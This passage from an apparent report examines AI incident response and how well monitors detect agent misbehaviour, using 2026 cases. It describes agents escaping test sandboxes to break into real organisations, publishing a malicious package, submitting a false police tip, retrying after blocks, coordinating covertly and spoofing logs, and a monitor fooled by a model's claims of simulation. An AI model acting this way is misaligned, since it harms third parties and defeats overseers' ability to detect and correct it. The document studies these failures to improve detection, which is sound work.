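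Revoking credentials is fast only if the operator knows which ones the agent has. At the workshop, Saul (2026), who leads the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers respond to incidents, advised organisations to list every key, account and delegated permission their AI systems use. He also advised them to prepare a decision tree showing what they can isolate without breaking the services they run, and the consequences of doing nothing. The security executive writing in TechRadar recommends giving each agent its own narrow, short-lived credential. Revoking one then affects nothing else, and any that the operator overlooks will expire. This arrangement fails if an agent has picked up a colleague's password, which works until somebody changes it.

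In an extreme form of the copying problem, an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model where nobody monitors it. The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA advise operators to watch closely for channels that would allow this, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. None of the responses in the table would reach a copy on someone else's computer unless it still needed the operator's credentials.

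Contracts can slow a response too. Model providers, cloud companies and resellers may each hold records or controls that the others need, and workshop participants wanted contracts to specify in advance who must notify whom and who must provide evidence. Otherwise, the shop might still be looking for the right phone number at its bank while payments are leaving. Participants also pointed out that an AI system may behave differently under the same conditions, so investigators may be unable to recreate the incident after stopping it.

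NIST plans to update its incident guide for AI, with one part on cybersecurity and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. MeriTalk notes that the road map sets no deadlines, so for now operators have to write their own procedures.

### Tumbler Ridge: a ban without a warning

Ending an AI system's involvement with a dangerous person may still leave that person free to act. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, first two family members at home and then a teaching assistant and five children at a school. OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

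OpenAI's abuse detection, which combines automated tools with human investigators, flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities". Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities* reports that OpenAI considered telling the police but found no credible or imminent planning, and its rule required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. About a dozen employees debated the case, and some urged managers to warn the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*. The managers decided not to, and OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

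The monitor and the review queue both worked, but the decision failed, at least in hindsight. According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), OpenAI said its threshold was high because unnecessary referrals raise privacy concerns and can be distressing, for example when police arrive unannounced at someone's home. Under the cost rule, a false alarm here harms an innocent person far more than a blocked request does.

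OpenAI has since changed how it applies the rule. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* describes a letter the company sent to Canada's AI minister in late February. The rule still refers to an imminent and credible risk, but OpenAI now makes more allowance for the fact that people planning violence may not mention a target, a method or a time. Mental health and behavioural professionals help with difficult cases. OpenAI said it would have referred the account under the new protocols.

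OpenAI also disclosed in the letter that the suspect had evaded the ban by opening a second account, which the company had only recently discovered. It promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban.

A referral to police in June 2025 might have changed what happened, but nobody can know. Police already knew the suspect from previous mental health calls, and OpenAI had not released the conversations when it sent the letter, so the public could not judge how specific they were. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued the company in California in September over its failure to warn police, but the suit's claims are allegations.

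OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown. Without one, it's impossible to tell how many referrals led police to a real danger and how many were false alarms. The company is also developing responses between doing nothing and calling the police, such as answering more cautiously after recent warning signs and ending chats in which the user fixates on violence.

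### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity that it traced to a spying campaign using its Claude models. In November, it publicly reported that a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state had tried to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. After detecting the activity, Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the campaign, while banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities.

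The bans could stop further attacks through those accounts, but they couldn't recover information the spies had already taken, or remove them from a network if they had another way in. Only the organisations themselves could remove the spies, and they needed a warning first. For an organisation the spies had already entered, the relevant response time therefore ended when it had secured its systems, which may have been well after the ban.

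Investigating before banning any accounts would also have been a familiar mistake, although there is a reason to wait, since banning the first account may tip off the attackers before the company has found the rest. Anthropic banned each account as it found it, giving up some secrecy to limit the harm. That seems right when intrusions are under way.

### Automatic stops, and who controls them

Some acts happen too fast for any person to review. Knight's program sent millions of orders, and more staff could not have approved each one, so only an automatic stop could have held them back. Even for slower acts, an automatic pause can keep the harm from growing while an alert waits for a reviewer.

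An automatic stop can also cause harm. Suppose a hospital's sepsis model flags four patients a day whom staff would otherwise treat late. If a false alarm shuts the model down for 12 hours, about two patients will get late treatment. Other people may depend on an AI service to translate for them at a clinic, or to read documents aloud if they're blind. The harm from cutting them off may never appear in the operator's logs, so it's easy to overlook.

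Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that operators who can't tell how far an AI incident extends may suspend an entire system unnecessarily. If the hospital can see that only one ward's data are faulty, it can switch off the warnings for just that ward. It should also decide in advance what will replace the model during a stop, such as an older version or more frequent checks by nurses.

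Narrow stops that are easy to undo should be easy to trigger. A monitor should be able to block an action or pause a session on its own, and the reviewer on duty should be able to end a session or revoke an agent's credentials without a manager's approval. A named person, with a deputy, should be on call at all hours to suspend a whole service under written conditions. People outside the company may notice the problem first, so they need a way to reach that person. The October practices include channels for such reports, according to National Law Review.

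Operators also need a rule for when the monitor fails. The practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering as well as misbehaviour by the agent. It is sensible to stop an agent in a hacking test whenever the monitor goes down, because stopping only delays the result. The hospital would probably do better to keep the sepsis model running for a while and have staff check its warnings.

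Lifting a stop should take more authority than triggering one. The agent should have no access to the controls, and the person waiting for its work shouldn't be the only one to decide after a serious alert, since most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. The user's decision may be enough for a single blocked step. After a control incident, the practices advise operators to restart the agents only after confirming that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and only if senior leaders accept the remaining risk. Because leaders can take days to agree, a service that people depend on needs someone on call who can restore a limited version within minutes, such as one that answers questions but can't make payments.

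## Testing detection against the AI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted on outside systems without permission, and the developers later published dates showing how long it took anyone to notice. Anthropic also ran its current monitors on transcripts from three of these incidents to see whether the monitors would have raised an alarm.

### When each incident began and who noticed

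Four of the incidents happened while Anthropic was testing its models' hacking skills. Each model had to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's machines. According to Anthropic's assessment of 9 September 2026, each model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations. The same outside partner had built all four tests.

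The dates for the Hugging Face attack come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) describes the last case in the table, in which an agent got past network limits during training and queried an outside chatbot.

| Incident | Start | Who found it, and when | Detection delay | What ended it | Notice to those affected |
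|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | At most 5 days for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI | The attack ran until 13 July; OpenAI moved to contain the agents after 20 July | Hugging Face knew first |
| Anthropic test: early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, in August | About 7 months | The run used up its computing budget | By 9 September |
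| Anthropic tests: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model | April at the earliest | Anthropic, on 24 July | Up to about 3 months | The attacks ended without anyone stepping in | 27 July, though Anthropic could not reach one organisation at first |
| Anthropic: 20 visa applications | May and August | Anthropic, in late September | 4 to 5 months for May, 1 to 2 for August | The State Department processed none of them | By 9 October |
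| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | Anthropic, on 28 September | 72 days | The police website marked it as spam | 7 October |
| OpenAI: agent in a training run | 20 September | OpenAI, by 25 September | At most 5 days | OpenAI stopped the run | – |

The list is incomplete. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) mentions six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour that OpenAI disclosed in September alone.

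In every case the agent had reached an outside system before its developer stopped it. Ordinary protections on the outside systems often did more to limit the harm than the developer did. The police website's spam filter kept the tip from investigators, and the State Department doesn't process incomplete forms. When Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, the registry's own security systems removed it within an hour, long before Anthropic knew that its model was responsible. None of these protections had to recognise an AI agent. They don't always work, though. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the two organisations the company could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

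There was an earlier warning of the Hugging Face attack than the table suggests. In a letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026), a member of Congress, points out that OpenAI admitted in its report that one of its teams saw its models communicating without authorisation in late May. Nobody escalated this observation, which came about six weeks before the attack. A faster detector would therefore have been little use unless someone had also understood what it had found.

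These delays can be badly wrong when calculated from public databases. The AI Incident Database's *Claude* page dates the Opus 4.7 incident to 30 July, the day Anthropic disclosed it. Anthropic had found the incident six days earlier, so using that date would give a detection delay of minus six days.

### What the transcript searches found and missed

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. It began the review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and found three incidents among 141,006 runs the next day. The evidence had been in storage for up to three months before Anthropic looked for it.

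Those three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after its tests, so it could easily have missed them all. A random 1% sample, for example, would have had a 6% chance of including any of the six.

Anthropic had used AI agents to search the transcripts so that it could disclose the incidents quickly, but the search missed a set of runs that also turned out to have internet access. Staff found that set, which included the January incident, in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Checking the list of runs searched against the list of every run the company had paid to compute might have helped, but a better classifier would not have, because it would never have received the missing transcripts.

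Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from training environments, agents that other agents had started, and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the scan a forensic exercise on a scale that almost no other developer could manage. The headline slightly overstates what the scan achieved, because Anthropic already knew about all four incidents. The scan's new finding was that nothing else as bad turned up. Finding four out of four known cases is reassuring but weak evidence of high recall. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all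 four about 6% of the time, and people who already know the cases can keep adjusting a search until it finds them.

Less than three weeks after Anthropic published this result, it discovered the police tip. The tip was already more than seven weeks old when the result came out, so its date doesn't explain why the search had not reported it. There are three likelier explanations:

- **It was less severe.** Anthropic claimed only that it had found nothing similar to or worse than the four break-ins. A false tip that went to a spam folder is neither.
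- **Internet access was part of the task.** The model's job was to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. A search for unexpected internet access has little to catch there. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. A monitor that compared the run with those instructions might reasonably have passed it.
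- **The search may not have covered it.** It included many of the non-hacking tests, not all of them.

The first explanation alone makes the two results compatible. The search supports the claim that there were no other break-ins as serious as these, but not the claim that there were no other incidents. AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that a later internal review found four more kinds of unintended behaviour, including form submissions and ways around access fees.

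According to AFP, Anthropic then switched off internet access during all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. NDTV Profit reports that the company restricted only some types of access. In either case, Anthropic evidently did not yet trust its monitors to catch the milder cases.

### Replaying the monitors on known incidents

In its September assessment, Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. Some of the monitors were never meant for hacking tests.

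| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitor, which blocks escapes from a test environment | "Reliably" caught, no figure | "Reliably" caught, no figure | "Reliably" caught, no figure |
| Product classifiers for hacking | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 66% of actions denied | 55% of actions denied | 7% of actions denied |
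| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged: missed | About 50% of actions during the attack flagged: caught | Caught, probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

The product classifiers had a perfect score, since a single flagged turn is enough to end a session, but this doesn't establish whether they can tell a run that has escaped from one that has not. They detect hacking, which is what these tests consist of, so they raised the alarm within the first 7,000 tokens, while processing the instructions and before the model had done anything. They also flagged many turns from before the models reached the internet. Such flags are useful in an ordinary product, but in a hacking test they would stop harmless runs too, which is why Anthropic doesn't use the classifiers there.

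Auto mode's results have to be read differently because denying an action doesn't end the run. When Anthropic resumed the Mythos 5 run from a denied action, the model often tried to get around the block and auto mode blocked it again. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a block. The research model rarely continued an attack after a block, but auto mode would have allowed 93% of its actions. Anthropic thinks this model's run looked unusually like a normal exercise, which auto mode had instructions to allow.

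Auto mode also asks the user for help after three denials in a row. If denials were independent, any three consecutive actions would have a 29% chance of triggering this request for Mythos 5, and about a 1 in 2,900 chance for the research model. The user may not be there to answer if a test runs overnight.

The offline monitor's failure is the most useful result. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this and treated the activity as permitted. Seeing the model's written reasoning made the monitor much worse at detection. When Anthropic removed that reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%.

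However, removing the reasoning everywhere would be the wrong fix. In the research model's run, the offline monitor reacted to the reasoning the model wrote after noticing the harm, and would probably have missed the incident without that reasoning. An operator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and have a person review any case where the results differ. This would double the cost of monitoring and add false alarms.

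Another Anthropic experiment suggests a simpler check. The company showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the agent's actions one at a time, without the history. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, only about 1% of the agent's actions were followed by reasoning in which the model clearly recognised such signs. A monitor that reads each result without the history might therefore avoid the bias that built up over the agent's long run. It would also need testing on simulated systems, because a model that calls nearly everything real would score well in this experiment.

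The exercise is based on three incidents. One consisted of four runs, and Anthropic studied one of those runs most closely. The replay did not include the January incident. The exercise provides no false-alarm rates, only the statement that the product classifiers and auto mode flag too much to be usable in hacking tests.

The miss is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. The offline monitor flagged 1% of Mythos 5's roughly 1,881 actions, or about 19. If it also flags 1% of the actions in harmless runs, those flags don't distinguish this run from a harmless one. If it flags only one harmless action in 10,000, 19 flags would stand out clearly, and a rule that counted flags per run could have caught this one.

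### What an alert after 30 minutes could have changed

The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic numbers the main actions in each run but does not give their times, so the estimates below assume that the actions were evenly spaced. The estimates are rough because an agent may finish one action in a second and wait an hour before the next.

| | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in the run | 1,881 | 2,074 |
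| First clear sign | Action 30: reaches the real internet | Action 1,816: finds the real company |
| First serious harm | Action 1,395: begins publishing the malicious package | Action 1,841: begins downloading users' email addresses |
| Time from sign to harm | 7 to 25 hours | 7 to 25 minutes |
| Time from sign to end of run | 10 to 33 hours | 1 to 4 hours |

For Mythos 5, an alert 30 minutes after the first sign would have left at least six and a half hours before the model published anything. The person on duty could have taken most of that time to respond and still prevented the harm.

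An alert after half an hour would have been too late to stop Opus 4.7 from starting to download the email addresses, and on a fast run the download would already have finished. The model deleted a user's account at action 1,911, which works out to 27 to 93 minutes after it found the company, so someone who responded to the alert at once could probably have prevented the deletion. To protect the data, the monitor would have had to block the download automatically.

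An alert 30 minutes after the run ended could not have prevented either harm. In the Mythos 5 case, it would have arrived roughly three to nine hours after the model began publishing the package. By then, 15 outside systems had installed the package, and the model had used one security company's leaked credentials to get into that company's database. But the affected organisations could have learned of the break-ins within about a day, instead of on 27 July, and changed their passwords much sooner.

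A late alert could have been far more useful in January, when the early version of Opus 4.6 found the same route to the internet that the research model later used. If a review had flagged that run the next morning, Anthropic and its partner could have closed the route, which would probably have prevented the research model's incident. They might also have checked the partner's other tests and found the mistakes behind the remaining two incidents. An alert that comes too late to stop one incident can therefore still help prevent others when the developer is about to run similar tests thousands of times.

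There was also time to act before the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour from 7 July, four days before the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board and coordinated work over several days. Messages between agents that are supposed to be isolated would be an obvious trigger for an alert.

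However, the agents tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A monitor that relied on those transcripts would sometimes have read false ones, so it would have needed network records the agents couldn't change.

Some of these incidents could have been prevented without a detector. The internet connection in Anthropic's tests was open before the models took their first action, so someone could have found the mistake by trying to reach an outside website from the test environment. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every test.

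### How much the replay proves

Anthropic built the live monitor in August to catch such escapes, when it already knew about the three main incidents. Catching them shows that the monitor works as intended, but a monitor that misses half of all new incidents would still catch three out of three one time in eight. The older monitors are better evidence of how well detection works on unexpected incidents. One missed the worst case, another barely reacted to the research model, and the product classifiers reacted to everything.

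The company also designed and ran the tests of its own tools. It published an embarrassing failure, which suggests that it wasn't looking only for favorable results. But outsiders can repeat very little of the work, because the company has released only one full transcript, from Mythos 5.

The choice of cases also biases the test in subtler ways. Like the AI Incident Database, the developers' disclosures mostly leave out monitors' successes, which makes monitors look worse than they are. Both sources also lack incidents that nobody has found, and this omission makes monitors look better. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

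On 10 August, 22 members of the House of Representatives asked Anthropic in a letter when it could have halted each incident, why its testing partner had noticed nothing, and how it would catch the next one in real time (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Anthropic replied on 24 August, and Casar called the reply insufficient on 2 September. He wrote that nothing in it suggested that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents, and that nobody outside the company could evaluate its claim about product safeguards while it withheld the logs.

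Anthropic published its long assessment and the Mythos 5 transcript a week later, answering part of the complaint. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to problems with the models, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. The House members had asked whether written reasoning alone could support that conclusion. In the September assessment, Anthropic conceded that it should have avoided such strong claims.

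The company says that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended, and that released models have protections that these tests lacked. Both claims are plausible, but neither addresses Casar's point about detection, because the product safeguards were switched off where the incidents happened. Nothing that was running at the time detected the incidents for up to seven months.

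METR could eventually provide a more independent answer. For its investigation at OpenAI, two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood worked on the company's premises for six days in total, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They reconstructed what the agents did and why, which is a different task from measuring how well OpenAI's monitors perform.

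METR has an initial eight-week agreement with Anthropic that gives it access to transcripts beyond the four incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. It does not appear to have published any findings on those incidents yet. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic concerns the use of AI in the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the incident investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) doesn't provide such findings either. It was based only on the company's report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

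According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. METR (2026) says an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and it promises a more detailed account.

### A test procedure for monitors

A better test would use the same incidents but add the cases and measurements that Anthropic's replay lacked. An operator could run it in eight steps.

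1. **Turn each past incident into a test case.** Keep the full transcript, the agent's permissions and the network records. Mark the first sign that a monitor could have used and the last moment at which stopping the agent would have prevented the harm. For Mythos 5, those are roughly actions 30 and 1,395.
2. **Hold some incidents back.** Do this before anyone adjusts the monitor, and split the collection by incident rather than by run. The four Opus 4.7 runs attacked the same company in much the same way, so a monitor adjusted on one of them has practically seen the other three.
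3. **Replay each case as if it were live.** At every point, the monitor should get only what had happened so far, at the sampling rate the company really uses. Include the human reviewers. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives.
4. **Vary the cases.** Remove the agent's reasoning, or add a false claim that somebody authorised the action. Replace the hacked company with a police website, or move the harmful act to much later in the run. If a small change makes the monitor miss the incident, it has probably learned the details of the old case.
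5. **Plant new cases.** Give agents tasks that tempt them to overstep, in environments that are safely closed, and run the monitor on the results.
6. **Add ordinary traffic.** Most of it should be a random sample of real work, but it should also include harmless runs that closely resemble the incidents. For a monitor of hacking tests, that means hundreds of hacking tests in which the agent stayed inside.
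7. **Test what happens after the alarm.** When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task just before its next action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%. A warning to the agent is therefore a poor substitute for a pause.
8. **Report recall, false alarms and delay together**, with the number of cases behind each figure.

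Anthropic already has material for the fifth step: it built a simulated version of its hacking incidents, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. At that rate, 150 runs would produce about 123 simulated incidents, compared with three real ones in the replay.

In November Anthropic published Siren, a test in which agents do routine maintenance in a deliberately flawed environment and can find useful files or login details outside it. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that Mythos 5 misused what it found in 25.8% of scenarios, while the newest models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. Siren measures the agents' behaviour, but its transcripts could also be used to test monitors. Collecting 100 cases of misuse for such a test would take about 390 scenarios with Mythos 5 and about 10,000 with a model that misbehaves 1% of the time.

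In a planted case, an agent may suspect a test and behave or explain itself differently than it would in a real one. In Siren, the newest models wrote that they might be in a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) points out that Siren's misuse rates also don't estimate how often such misuse happens in everyday work. Planted cases are good for comparing two monitors and finding blind spots, but real incidents that the operator held back are a better guide to recall in practice, even though there are few of them.

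The sixth step needs far more runs than the others. If a monitor raises no false alarms in 3,000 harmless sessions, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. At a company with a million sessions a day, that would mean about 1,000 false alarms a day, enough to swamp the real alerts. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the operator needs about 300,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms. Developers have that much traffic, so they have little excuse for omitting this figure.

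An invented result shows why the figures belong together. Two monitors face the same 40 held-back incidents and 100,000 harmless sessions.

| | Checks each action live | Reads each session at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents flagged | 32 of 40 (80%) | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| Incidents flagged before the harm was complete | 26 of 40 (65%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| False alarms | 300 (0.3%) | 50 (0.05%) |
| Median delay after the first sign | 4 minutes | 9 hours |

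The monitor that reads sessions at the end is clearly better on recall and false alarms, but it would prevent very little of the harm in those sessions. An operator who wanted to stop incidents would choose the live monitor or run both. The 65% figure is also uncertain because there were only 40 incidents, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%.

Every time an operator adjusts a monitor after seeing its results on the held-back incidents, those incidents become a little less useful as a test, so they eventually have to be replaced. Publication creates a similar problem. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on its analysis, but the transcript may end up in the training data of future models, including models that serve as monitors. Developers could give some of their unpublished transcripts to an outside body such as METR, which could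 test each company's monitors on incidents from all the companies and publish only the scores.
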